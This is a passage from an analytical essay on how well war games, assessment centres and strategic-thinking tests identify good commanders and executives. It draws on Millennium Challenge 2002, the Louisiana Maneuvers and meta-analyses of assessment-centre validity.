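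The first of these exercises, in 2019, was the Marines' largest since the Cold War, according to Breaking Defense's *Marines Tested Commandant's New Vision In Largest Marine Exercise Since Cold War* (2019). The 2nd Marine Division came from North Carolina to fight troops from two other Marine regiments, along with British Royal Marines and a Canadian helicopter squadron. The defenders were outnumbered, but they had portable GPS jammers, swarms of small drones and equipment to disrupt radios. One of their regiments was based at Twentynine Palms and knew the ground.

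Major General David Furness, who commanded the division, had wanted such an exercise since he took command in 2018. In the Marine Corps Gazette's *MWX 1-20 Summary from CG, 2d MARDIV* (2020), he calls the division's performance "far from perfect" and says he can't imagine a better way to test a unit. His Marines struggled to understand what their radios and other electronics revealed to the enemy. They also had trouble treating large numbers of casualties with few medical staff near the front and recovering damaged vehicles without attracting fire. Afterward the division revised its operating procedures and its long-range training plan.

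Furness had asked for the exercise and commanded one side of it, so he was likely to think it worthwhile. His admissions about the division's weaknesses are more convincing, because he had no obvious reason to invent them. He also says he wanted the results of his decisions to be real rather than computer-simulated. They were real in that tired people had to carry out the decisions, but controllers still ruled on the effects of shelling.

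In his summary, he doesn't name a winner or grade his subordinate commanders. General David Berger, who had succeeded Neller, told Breaking Defense that he was ready to see everyone fail, including commanders, and that "we must allow them to fail and learn from those mistakes". The Corps was using free play to improve units, much as the Army uses its training centers.

An assessor could still learn something about individual commanders. Hanson describes a smaller exercise in early 2019 in which an attacking battalion's drones detected large numbers of defenders walking around the district of a mock city that the battalion had planned to enter. Its commander attacked through the industrial district instead and achieved complete surprise. An observer could follow that decision from the drone report to the new order, and could judge it without knowing how the attack ended.

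In the same exercise, the British Royal Marines hid howitzers by pushing the barrels into the windows of buildings and covering the rest with nets and debris. They wheeled the guns into the street to fire and then hid them again. They also built dummy guns with supplies from a local hardware store. The Americans never found and destroyed all the real guns. These tactics, which no scripted event would have included, tested the Americans' search methods better than a row of old tank hulks would have.

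Other results had more to do with training than with any one commander's skill. In the summer exercise, none of the seven rifle companies met an enemy rifle company, because artillery and aircraft kept destroying them first. In an earlier exercise, aircraft found a battalion's forward command post in the open and "killed" the battalion commander. That spring, so many leaders were "killed" that corporals took charge of platoons. These losses tested whether junior Marines could take over, which a commander can prepare them for, but they also ended the evidence about the commanders who were "killed."

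### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known argument about free play concerns Millennium Challenge, an exercise that U.S. Joint Forces Command ran in July and August 2002. It involved 13,500 people and combined live troops with computer simulation. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. Two of the supporting ideas were effects-based operations, which combine military force with diplomacy, information and economic pressure, and operational net assessment, a method for analyzing an adversary as a whole system.

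In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force, Blue, faced Red, the forces of a rogue general who controlled part of a Middle Eastern country. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general. His report on the exercise, Van Riper (2002), *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, stayed secret until 2024. Jones describes how he got it released, eleven years after requesting it, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

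Van Riper says he struck first because war looked certain. Blue had sent demands with a July 27 deadline and rebuffed his two attempts to talk, and American forces had been gathering in the Gulf for weeks. On July 26 he held an air rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue didn't react. When more American amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, he decided to attack.

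He had also planned for an enemy that could intercept almost any electronic message. Couriers carried his most sensitive orders, and control towers directed aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. According to Jones, Red's missiles sank nineteen ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. Other accounts give different numbers, and OODA Loop describes a strike on a fleet of 16. Slate credits speedboats on suicide missions, now a popular part of the story, but Van Riper writes that his small boats had minimal effect.

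**The refloated ships.** A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience used the simulation's results to estimate the damage. The control group overruled that estimate and declared only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says the group started from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise and worked backward.

Kernan gave reasons to distrust the simulation too. The real ships taking part had to stay in narrow training lanes close to the coast. The computer moved the simulated fleet to match them, which put the fleet within sight of the enemy when the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The organizers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defense systems because those systems kept shooting at civilian traffic.

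Van Riper's report partly answers this. Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, so the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and counted again. This took only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, off the list. But the recount does not correct for the fleet's position or for any weakness in its defenses against missiles launched from ships or the shore. Blue would probably have lost more than four minor ships, but nobody can say whether it would have lost a carrier.

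The restart alone would have done limited harm, but the control group kept intervening afterward, so Red could not fight freely. The following examples come from Van Riper's report.

- On July 29 the exercise director began sending orders for Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. From then on the director and Blue's own senior adviser set the main battlefield conditions.
- Messages from the control group told Red to switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any survivors that still stood in the way.
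- When Blue could not gather enough strength to attack four islands, the control group had Red's troops on two of them surrender.
- Blue could not find the Red commander, so the control group scripted his location every day until his planned death on August 9.

The rule barred Red from initiating combat only between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the organizers had too few staff for full operations. Jones overstates it by writing that Red could no longer initiate combat although Blue could.

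The organizers never let Red use its chemical weapons, which Van Riper considered its most important advantage. The director told him that a chemical attack did not suit the character he was playing. The organizers later refused on grounds of secrecy, because Blue's response would have required a higher classification than the exercise had. Kernan told reporters that transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so troops could not wait for contaminated ground to clear. All three explanations may be true, but only the first concerns how a real enemy would behave.

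**The organizers' defense.** Kernan argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The organizers had a long list of systems and procedures to try, real troops in place, and about 17 days. Ending the event after the first attack would have wasted most of that. They once forced the Blue commander into a risky raid to see how fast his headquarters could plan it. Kernan said it hardly mattered for this purpose whether the commander won. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on simulated adversaries, told Jones that refloating the fleet was reasonable if the command needed it to carry out the experiment.

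This is a good defense of the restart, because an organization can test a communications system in a scripted battle. But it can't use Blue's victory in that battle as evidence that the new concepts work against an enemy who adapts. Kernan had also said beforehand that Van Riper would have a chance to win. Van Riper's conclusion that the result was "preordained" from at least July 31 is hard to dispute, given the messages he quotes.

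Van Riper's critics can fairly reply that the organizers did not approve everything they tested. Kernan said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the two that Van Riper criticized most, needed more work.

The exercise revealed little about Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell. His headquarters was a late replacement for one that had left for Afghanistan. The organizers required his staff to use experimental tools, and training lanes determined where his ships were. Cash said that Bell sensed the attack coming when his staff did not. That might count in his favor, or it might raise the question of why he didn't act.

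The exercise provides somewhat more evidence about Van Riper's strategic competence, because he found a weakness and built a plan around it. But the weakness came partly from the simulation, and he lost control of his forces before anyone could see whether he could win a campaign.

The clearest finding was a failure in the plan that Blue was testing. Cash said that the net assessment, which was supposed to let the staff "see all, know all", was failing before Red attacked. The assessment's own July 15 summary included a warning that Red was practicing to hit a valuable American unit with missiles from ships and aircraft at nearly the same time, but the staff did not act on it. Errors in the simulation of the battle can't explain this failure, because it came before the battle.

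The rules also failed. Kernan said the organizers "didn't even think about" what would happen when they moved the simulated fleet toward the shore, and they noticed only when Red attacked.

### The Louisiana Maneuvers of 1941

In September 1941 the US Army used a large free-play exercise to choose corps commanders. George Marshall, its chief of staff, had seen in the First World War what happened when generals took over a corps, which consists of several divisions, without having commanded a division in operations. The Marshall Foundation's *"Learn How to Fight as a Team" Writes Marshall* (2022) says that he asked Lieutenant General Leslie McNair, who ran the maneuvers, to grade the division commanders so that Marshall could choose from among them.

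More than 400,000 soldiers in 19 divisions took part in the Louisiana Maneuvers, which covered 3,400 square miles. Lieutenant General Ben Lear commanded the Red Army and Lieutenant General Walter Krueger the Blue Army. The National WWII Museum's *The Louisiana Maneuvers* recounts that after the first phase, the two sides took four days to separate, reorganize and return to their starting lines. This was also a restart, but it came between phases and didn't rescue either side in the middle of a battle.

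In the second phase, Blue was twice as large as Red, and the 2nd Armored Division had moved from Red to Blue. Blue surrounded Red near Shreveport, and headquarters stopped the exercise just before the final battle, according to Stephen F. Austin State University. Krueger went on to command an army in the Pacific, while Lear's career stalled. Blue's victory is weak evidence that Krueger was the better general, because he had twice as many troops.

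George Patton's tanks reached Red's rear by driving through Texas, which was off limits. The maneuver showed initiative, and Patton later became famous for moving fast in war. But commanders who respected the boundary could not use the same route, so an umpire who allowed the maneuver was no longer testing them all on the same problem. Van Riper's attack on a badly placed fleet raises a similar question. A real enemy would exploit any gap it found, so a test that punishes commanders for doing so will select the wrong people. But exploiting a gap that exists only in the exercise is not evidence of skill in war.

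Defense Media Network's *The Last and Largest Wargame Before World War II* reports that 31 of the 42 corps and division commanders lost their commands or moved to jobs that ended their careers. It names Omar Bradley, Matthew Ridgway, James Van Fleet and J. Lawton Collins among those who rose, and says Dwight Eisenhower became a brigadier general.

These numbers don't show how much performance in the maneuvers affected the commanders' careers. The 42 commanders must include men from other maneuvers that year, since Louisiana had only 19 divisions. Marshall was also rebuilding the Army's leadership at the time, and could just as easily have removed a general for age, health or an old reputation as for performing badly in September. Since most of the 31 never got another chance to lead, nobody can check whether they would have done worse than their replacements.

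The officers' later promotions are not clear evidence either. Bradley ran the Army's Infantry School that year, so his promotion can't have depended on how he commanded in Louisiana. Mark Clark rose from lieutenant colonel to major general by April 1942, but he had helped organize the maneuvers and drew their boundaries on a highway map. According to Stephen F. Austin State University's *The Careers of the Officers Involved in the Louisiana Manuevers*, the General Staff noticed both Clark and Eisenhower for their planning and logistics. For these two, the maneuvers were demanding staff work done in front of the people who controlled promotions.

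McNair's grades were still better evidence than a peacetime file alone. He could see whether a general kept hundreds of vehicles moving across a few bridges, and whether the general noticed when a plan had failed. Gabel reports in *The U.S. Army GHQ maneuvers of 1941* that Marshall saw the maneuvers as a "combat college for troop leading". They probably exposed some officers who could not handle a large force and gave others a chance to confirm what Marshall already suspected.

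The maneuvers were less reliable for judging weapons. McNair favored tank destroyers, guns designed to stop tanks, and thought the maneuvers had proved them superior, but combat later showed otherwise. When umpires decide which weapon destroys which, an exercise can easily confirm what the people who wrote the rules already believed.

### What one exercise can reveal

If the better of two commanders wins 60 percent of evenly matched contests, the winner of a single exercise will be the better commander only 60 percent of the time. Unequal forces and partial resets make the result even harder to interpret. The Marine Corps scheduled two of its warfighting exercises for 2026, so few colonels will command in enough of them to produce a useful record of wins.

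It takes much less evidence to establish a failure or a new option, because a single case can show that something is possible. One Royal Marines exercise showed that American drones could miss a howitzer in a window, and one attack in Millennium Challenge showed that a staff could have the right intelligence and still be surprised. Someone still has to check that the result didn't depend on a quirk of the exercise. The howitzer result passes easily because the guns, drones and buildings were all real. The sinking of the fleet in Millennium Challenge is doubtful until someone repeats it with the ships in their normal positions and their defenses switched on.

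Assessors can also use an exercise to rule people out more easily than to rank them. If a commander ignores clear reports, or leaves a headquarters in the open after enemy aircraft have found it, assessors can recognize the mistake without relying on a close ruling by the umpires. Exhaustion or a poor staff may explain a single mistake of this kind, so assessors should treat it as a reason to examine the commander further rather than as proof of incompetence.

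To compare good commanders, an exercise would have to be repeated, ideally with the same forces and with the commanders swapping sides. That is hardly practical with live troops, since Millennium Challenge alone took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. Kernan said afterward that he would prefer to test concepts mostly in simulation, where the organizers can stop after a failure, reset and rerun the battle without wasting the troops' time. Simulation would also give each commander more trials, but an error in the simulation would recur in every trial.

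## Assessment centers and strategic simulations for executives

An assessment center can put one candidate through several trials because each trial is small. It needs a few rooms, some trained assessors and a day or two, whereas a free-play exercise can occupy whole regiments. Companies have used the method for decades to choose managers, and the US Army adopted a version in 2019 to assess candidates for battalion command.

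*The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson, 2007) counts a procedure as an assessment center even if it lasts only two hours and only one of its selection methods is a simulation. An employer can therefore learn little about the quality of a particular center from the name alone.

### One candidate's day

Suppose a company needs a new division head, and Maria, who runs a regional sales office, is one of six candidates. She first works alone on an in-tray task, which contains 25 messages left by a manager, including an angry letter from a big customer, a resignation and two requests for the same money. She has an hour to answer, delegate or postpone each one. Some of the messages are connected. The resigning employee was the only person dealing with the angry customer, and Maria will notice this only if she reads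 everything before she replies.

The next exercise is a leaderless group discussion. The six candidates have 45 minutes to divide an investment budget, and each has instructions to argue for a different project. Assessors sit along the wall, each watching one or two candidates. Maria has real rivals here, but all six candidates also want to look cooperative, so they compete less aggressively.

After lunch she meets a role player who acts as a talented subordinate whose work has become careless. The role player reacts to what she says but isn't trying to beat her. Finally she gets a business case, a file on a company's costs, customers and competitors. She has two hours to write a recommendation, which she then defends to two assessors. The business case is the closest thing to strategy in the day, but the competitors in the file never respond to her plan. Unless an assessor asks how they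 would respond, she could do well with a plan that any real competitor would counter within a month.

The assessors write down what Maria says and does, then rate her on several qualities, which psychologists call dimensions. Each assessor does this alone so that a senior or talkative colleague can't sway the others. Her ratings, from 1 to 5, might look like this.

| | In-tray | Group discussion | Role-play | Business case | Average |
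| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Organizing and planning | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

*Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* (Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008) reports that some centers rate candidates after every exercise, as here, and others only after the last one. The assessors then combine the ratings by formula or by discussion. A simple average gives Maria 3.4. In a discussion, the assessors might decide that the head of a division can't be so ineffective in a group, and give her a 3. Formulas tend to beat expert judgment when cues are weak, which is a reason to prefer the average. Hermelin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two approaches, but their data were very unlikely to reveal one.

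### Wartime origins and the AT&T study

The Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency of the Second World War, had to choose people for secret work, often behind enemy lines. Its psychologists brought candidates to a country estate for several days of tasks and interviews. In one well-known task, the candidate had to direct two helpers in building a wooden frame within a time limit. The helpers secretly worked for the assessors, and their job was to be lazy, clumsy and insulting. The psychologists had great difficulty checking their judgments afterward, because the recruits went to very different jobs overseas and few people had seen enough of their work to rate it.

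American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which then ran most of the US telephone system, gave the method a much better test in its Management Progress Study, which began in 1956. Psychologists put several hundred young managers through an assessment center, withheld the results from everyone who decided on promotions, and followed the managers' careers for years.

If bosses see assessment scores, the scores can influence promotions and so appear to predict them. Suppose a center's scores are random, but bosses read them and therefore promote 60 percent of the high scorers and 30 percent of the low scorers. If half the managers are high scorers, the scores will have a correlation of about 0.3 with promotion, as high as the correlations at many real centers. AT&T kept its scores secret from bosses, and the men whom the assessors had expected to reach middle management still got there more often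 than the others.

Even when ratings are kept secret, assessors and bosses may share the same idea of what a manager looks like. If both are impressed by confident men with deep voices, the ratings will predict promotion even if a deep voice doesn't help the company.

*The Personnel Assessment Center*, a doctoral thesis by Vogels (1973), reports that many organizations followed AT&T in adopting the method within a few years, but that almost nobody had studied its effects on the people assessed. Those effects could also bias later research, because a manager who hears about a poor result may stop trying for promotion, which makes the prediction come true even if no boss sees the result.

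### How well the ratings predict

In 1987 Barbara Gaugler and colleagues combined the available studies and estimated the validity of assessment centers at 0.37, the figure that Meriac and colleagues cite. The 1987 estimate for ratings of job performance alone was 0.36. Twenty years later Hermelin and colleagues combined 27 correlations from newer studies, covering 5,850 people, and got 0.28.

The correlation they actually observed was only 0.17. Correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.20. They then corrected for the fact that supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Supervisors' ratings have a reliability of about 0.52, and the usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

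0.20 / √0.52 ≈ 0.28

So 0.28 is an estimate of how well the centers would predict ratings from perfectly consistent supervisors. It is the better figure for judging how well a center measures what matters to supervisors, but an employer predicting next year's actual ratings should expect about 0.20. Even perfectly consistent supervisors could be wrong about who is good at the job.

The 0.28 figure may be too high, because some organizations may have run small studies, got disappointing results and never published them. Of the 27 correlations, 20 were above the average and only 6 below it, and the imbalance was greater among small studies, as one would expect if this had happened. The figure may also be too low, because centers are expensive and companies usually screen out weak applicants first. Six of the studies reported how well ability tests predicted performance when companies gave them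 at the same stage as the center. The average correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.22 to 0.29 for such tests in general. Earlier screening had probably already removed most people with low ability, which would have weakened the center's own correlation too.

### The dispute over range restriction

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered the estimated validity of most leading selection methods by 0.10 to 0.20, mainly by correcting less for range restriction. Their estimate for assessment centers fell from 0.37 to 0.29.

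Restriction is direct when an employer hires people by their scores on the very test that researchers are studying. The standard correction is then

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. Suppose a company hires exactly the top half of its applicants by test score. If the applicants' scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, the scores of the people hired will have a standard deviation of about 6, so U is 10/6 ≈ 1.67. A correlation of 0.20 among the people hired then becomes

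1.67 × 0.20 / √(1 + 0.04 × (2.78 − 1)) ≈ 0.32

This is a big correction, and it is right for this company. But most validity studies test current employees, whom the company hired in some other way, perhaps by an interview. The interview restricts the range of test scores only as far as interview and test agree. If they correlate at rzx, and the interview scores of the people hired have a standard deviation uz times that of all applicants, then the standard deviation of the test scores shrinks by the factor

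ux = √(1 − rzx² × (1 − uz²))

The table shows how much this changes the result. The last two rows use the smaller shrinkage in the formula for direct restriction, which is only a rough guide when the restriction is indirect.

| How the company hired the people in the study | Their standard deviation as a share of the applicants' | A correlation of 0.20 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top half on the test itself | 0.60 | 0.32 |
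| Top half on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Top tenth on an interview that correlates 0.7 with the test | 0.77 | 0.26 |

Sackett and colleagues think most studies of current employees resemble the second row, although earlier analysts corrected them as if they were closer to the first. They recommend making no correction when nobody knows how severe the restriction was.

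Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that making no correction amounts to assuming there was no restriction. They point out that restriction varies by type of test. In past research, people in validity studies had about 90 percent of the normal spread in personality scores but only about 70 percent in ability scores. They would estimate applicants' spread from national norms, reduced somewhat because applicants for any one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole.

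Sackett and colleagues also cite large reviews in which studies of current employees and studies of applicants found roughly the same correlations, which suggests that restriction was about equally severe in both. This is their best evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because applicants try harder on a test than current employees do and have more reason to fake their answers, and these effects could have hidden a difference in restriction. They accept that restriction can be serious in a case like the third row, but find it implausible that the average study was like that.

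For assessment centers the critics' point has some force, because of the evidence that companies screen candidates beforehand. Sackett and colleagues have since raised their own estimate from 0.29 to 0.33, but for a different reason. They had assumed a reliability of 0.60 for ratings of job performance, and newer research put it at 0.46 for managers, who are the people most likely to go through a center. (The less supervisors agree, the higher the corrected validity.)

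All these estimates are averages, and validity varies between centers. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that about one center in ten would have a validity below 0.17. The researchers suspect that some organizations take shortcuts in designing exercises or training assessors. In Gaugler's data, validity was higher when the assessors included both psychologists and managers.

### What a correlation of 0.3 means for a choice

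If a test has a correlation of 0.3 with performance, and both follow a normal curve, the share of people above the median on the test who are also above the median in performance is

1/2 + arcsin(0.3)/π ≈ 0.60

Of 100 candidates who score above average at an assessment center, about 60 will perform above average in the job, compared with 50 if the candidates were picked at random.

The dispute about corrections to validity estimates makes little difference to a single choice between two candidates. The candidate with the higher assessment score would be the better performer 59 percent of the time if the validity is 0.28, and 62 percent of the time if it is 0.37.

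Employers gain more when they select a smaller share of candidates. Someone in the top tenth of scores has about a 70 percent chance of being an above-average performer, and the group's average performance is about half a standard deviation above that of all candidates. A company that fills 200 posts a year this way would benefit a lot, but an army choosing one theater commander would still face a 30 percent chance of picking a below-average candidate, even if the correlation of 0.3 held for that job.

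### The exercise effect

In Maria's table, the ratings within each column are almost the same, while those in each row vary widely. She got a 4 for communication in the in-tray task and a 2 in the group discussion. A bad hour could explain one candidate's scores, but studies of many candidates also find that ratings of different dimensions in one exercise often agree more than ratings of one dimension in different exercises. Psychologists call this the exercise effect, and it is awkward for a method meant to measure qualities such as problem solving. Spangenberg and Theron cite research which concluded that the exercises, rather than stable characteristics of the candidates, determine the ratings.

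Researchers disagree about how much of the difference in ratings comes from exercises rather than dimensions. Meriac and colleagues describe three large reviews. A 2001 review found that exercises and dimensions accounted for equal shares, a 2004 review found that exercises accounted for much more, and a 2006 review found that exercises accounted for only slightly more.

The assessors may be the cause. If Maria says little in the group discussion, an assessor may form a poor general impression and mark her down on everything, including planning, for which the discussion provided hardly any evidence. Too many vague dimensions would make this worse. Reviewers have counted up to 168 labels for dimensions in the research, though nearly all fit into seven broader groups.

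Or the scores may differ because people behave differently in different situations. Maria may write clearly but freeze in front of rivals. In that case her 4 and her 2 are both correct, and it is a mistake to expect a single level of "communication".

Defenders of dimensions also argue that averaging ratings across exercises makes them more reliable. A rating from one exercise is like one question on a long exam, and scores on single questions usually correlate weakly with each other. Suppose ratings of problem solving in any two exercises correlate at 0.3. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the average over four exercises a reliability of 4 × 0.3 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.63, compared with 0.3 for a single rating. Most studies of the exercise effect examined single ratings, but employers mostly use averages.

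The overall rating predicts performance despite this effect, since the studies behind the figures of 0.28 to 0.37 used ratings that already contained it. A more serious challenge is that cheaper tests might predict performance just as well. One 2003 review found that ability and personality scores together had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall rating, and suggested that companies might replace centers with written tests. An earlier summary found that centers explained only 2 percentage points more of the variation in performance than ability tests alone. But Meriac and colleagues combined 48 samples and found that ratings on the separate dimensions, used instead of the overall rating, explained a sizeable share of performance that ability and personality did not.

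The exercise effect matters to anyone looking for strategists. A center can easily add "strategic thinking" to its list of dimensions, but a high rating may mostly mean that the candidate is good at business cases. If people behave differently in different situations, a company that needs someone to out-think competitors should include an exercise in which a competitor counters the candidate's moves.

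### Streufert's strategic simulations

Siegfried Streufert, a psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, tried to measure strategic thinking more directly. In *Training for Cognitive Complexity*, a 1987 report for the Army Research Institute, Streufert, Pogash and Piasecki argue that able leaders fail at senior levels because they look at a problem from only one side. Their examples include Napoleon, who thought he had won when he took Moscow, and the Coca-Cola executives who trusted a taste test and launched New Coke. These examples are weak evidence because Streufert and his colleagues picked people whose decisions had turned out badly and then found the flaw in their thinking.

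The team looks for a style of thinking with four parts. Differentiation is seeing a situation in several ways, and integration is connecting those views in a single plan. Flexibility is being able to change the connections, and adaptation is knowing when an emergency calls for quick action instead of planning. The team first tried to measure these with a 253-item questionnaire. Its questions could identify some people who lacked the ability, but too few questions could identify people who had it, so the team turned to simulation.

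In the resulting test, now called the Strategic Management Simulation, a participant plays a decision-maker during a crisis and receives a series of messages. *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?* (Satish, Mendell and colleagues, 2012) used a version in which participants pick their decisions from a menu whenever they like, for about an hour and a half. Everyone gets the same amount of information at the same points, which makes participants easy to compare. But it also means that events depend only partly on the participant's actions, and no opponent is trying to win.

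The program scores how people make decisions but does not score whether those decisions were good. For example, it checks whether participants link decisions, such as ordering trucks now in order to deliver food later. Satish and colleagues list nine main scores, including initiative, use of information and breadth of approach. The "basic strategy" score is the number of strategic actions. A participant with an elaborate plan that would fail could therefore outscore one with a simple plan that would work.

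Ignoring the content of decisions made the scores more consistent. When people went through two different scenarios, scores for how they decided mostly correlated between 0.7 and 0.9, while scores for what they decided showed no meaningful correlation. *The Problem of Determining an "Individualized" Simulation's Validity as an Assessment Tool*, by Anderson and Lawton, reports a similarly disappointing result for a business game in which students run a whole company. Students' performance when they played alone was unrelated to their performance in a group, their peers' ratings of their strategic skill, and their grades on a written case.

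Streufert's team validated the simulation by comparing managers' scores with their income and promotions, allowing for age. Several scores were significantly related to these outcomes. But there were more than thirty measures, so one or two would probably have passed the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The managers had also built their careers before taking the test, and those who had held senior jobs may have scored higher because of what they learned there.

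People can also learn to score well. Streufert and colleagues gave some participants a ten-chapter computer course between two simulations, including seven chapters on the theory and two of practical hints. In the second simulation, their planning score was about 27 percent higher, and a score for strategic breadth was 83 percent higher. Untrained participants did not improve consistently. Streufert and colleagues conclude that training can improve strategic thinking. However, the trainees had just read about the habits that raise scores, and nobody checked whether they made better decisions at work.

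Later uses of the test do little to settle whether its scores are linked to real strategic success. Satish and colleagues gave it to 22 people in a room with varying levels of carbon dioxide. At the highest level, 2,500 parts per million, seven of the nine scores fell sharply, while the score for focused activity rose. The researchers called for the findings to be confirmed. One of them, Streufert, has a company that sells the test, so independent studies of its link to strategic success would be more convincing.

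### Jaques's time horizons

Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychologist, measured the level of a job by its time span, the longest time that a superior allows for any task in it. A shop-floor worker may have to finish every task within days, while a chief executive may be working on a plan for 2045. Jaques believed that organizations have natural levels, with boundaries at time spans such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, and that people differ in how far ahead they can handle complex work.

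The Army Research Institute sponsored studies to test whether this held for generals. In *Military Applications of Stratified Systems Theory*, Jacobs describes interviews with 32 generals and admirals in the office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Jaques could work out the time span for 25 of them.

| Rank | Typical time span | Civilian equivalent, according to Jaques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One star | 3 to 4 years | General manager |
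| Two stars | 6 to 8 years | Head of a subsidiary |
| Three stars | 12 to 15 years | Corporate vice president |
| Four stars | 20 to 25 years | Head of a large corporation |

The last row is less solid than it looks. The interviews behind it included no four-star officers, so Jaques inferred their time span from what the other interviewees told him. A second set of interviews included eight four-star officers. Four gave 20 years or more, but the other four gave 10 years or less. Three-star generals' answers ranged from under 5 years to over 20. *Senior Leadership Performance Requirements at the Executive Level* (Jaques, Clement and colleagues, 1986) nevertheless concludes that the top posts need a horizon of 20 years or more.

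Even a perfect pattern would describe jobs rather than people, since a general can be responsible for a 20-year weapons program and run it badly. To assess individuals, Gillian Stamp, a colleague of Jaques, developed an interview called the Career Path Appreciation, which is supposed to show how complex a problem someone can handle. Stamp (1988) followed lower and middle managers for 4 to 13 years and reported correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 between the interview's predictions and the level of responsibility the managers reached.

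These figures would make the interview two to three times as good as an assessment center, and the highest is hard to believe. Two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Lewis (1993), in *Career Path Appreciation (CPA) Data Reduction and Analysis*, studied 148 officers at the US Army War College and found that the interview had an inter-rater reliability of 0.81. Even if the other measure were perfectly reliable, the highest correlation one could expect would be √0.81 = 0.9. The interview would reach that only if luck, health and well-timed vacancies, along with everything else except the ability it measures, had no effect on managers' careers. Part of the correlation may also reflect where people started, since a middle manager is likely to end up higher than a supervisor. Lewis found only modest evidence that the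 scores measured what they should.

Some strategic jobs probably require a long time horizon. But a person can think 20 years ahead and be wrong about all of it, and the interview has no opponent to expose the mistake.

### Think Like a Commander

The Army's Think Like a Commander is the tool most closely tied to fighting. This training program teaches officers to notice what matters when a battle stops going to plan. One of its eight themes, "Model a Thinking Enemy", is a reminder that the enemy is also trying to win.

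Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007), in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, turned the program into a test. Officers watched three short videos, each presenting a tactical problem. After each video, they had ten minutes to list what a commander should consider before deciding. Two raters compared the lists with 16 considerations that a panel of experts had chosen for each video. The raters' total scores agreed well, at 0.87.

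The 143 officers who took the test ranged from lieutenants to lieutenant colonels. Those who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan noticed 40 percent of the experts' points on average, while the others noticed 33 percent, a difference of about one point out of 16. Captains, majors and lieutenant colonels all scored higher than lieutenants, but the three higher ranks did not differ significantly from one another.

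Shadrick and colleagues take this as support for the test, since experienced officers ought to do better. That is reasonable, but the Army did not send officers to war at random, and those who went may have already been different. Among lieutenants, deployment made no detectable difference. The study also didn't measure how well the officers commanded, so it can't show whether captains with higher scores command better.

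As with Streufert's simulation, training raised scores quickly. Shadrick and Lussier, in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program*, found that captains improved significantly at spotting the important information, even though their time fell from 15 minutes for the first video to 3 for the last. Captains who had taken the course but never served in Iraq or Afghanistan scored higher than captains who had served there without taking it. The two groups saw different videos, and only the trained captains knew the eight themes and had received feedback on earlier answers, so their higher scores may not mean that the course teaches tactical thinking very efficiently. If the Army used the test for promotion, it would have to give all candidates the same preparation, or it would partly be selecting those with the best coaching.

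The test has two other limits as a measure of strategic competence. First, it stops before the officer makes a decision, so someone who notices the right things but would choose badly can still score well. Second, it scores answers against the experts' list, so an officer who sees an opportunity that the whole panel missed gets no credit for it, even though an army would want this ability in a strategist.

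### Promotion is not strategic success

None of the tools aimed at strategic thinking has a live opponent, and researchers compared none of them with the results of real strategies.

| Tool | What it scores | What researchers compared it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic Management Simulation | How many decisions people make and how they link them | Income and promotions, allowing for age |
| Time span | The longest task in a job | Military rank |
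| Career Path Appreciation | How complex a problem someone can handle, judged from an interview | Level of management reached later |
| Think Like a Commander | Share of the experts' considerations that an officer notices | Rank and service in Iraq or Afghanistan |

Assessment centers have the same gap, because they are usually validated against supervisors' ratings. These ratings are easy to collect and good enough for many jobs, but a supervisor in peacetime or a stable market mostly sees whether someone is reliable, pleasant and organized.

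An assessment center can predict supervisors' ratings without predicting strategic success at all. Suppose a center's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with strategic success. The correlation between the scores and strategic success could be anything from −0.82 to 1. If the scores add no information about strategic success beyond what the ratings contain, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In that case, of 100 candidates who scored above the median at the center, about 53 would be above the median in strategic success.

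## How the US military has tested candidates for command since 2019

In summer 2019 the US Army put 27 candidates for battalion command through a trial assessment center. Twenty-three were alternates, who would get a command only if someone ahead of them on the selection board's list dropped out. The other four came from the top tenth of the officers the board had chosen.

McConville and McGee, the generals who led the reform, report that eight of the 26 alternates the Army invited failed or withdrew. Three withdrew beforehand, so five of the 23 who took part seem to have failed. Some could not meet the fitness or weight standards, and others showed signs of toxic behavior or lacked the reasoning ability the Army wanted. Those who passed moved up or down the list by an average of eight places, and the officer previously ranked last came first. All four of the board's favorites passed, but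 some alternates outscored them.

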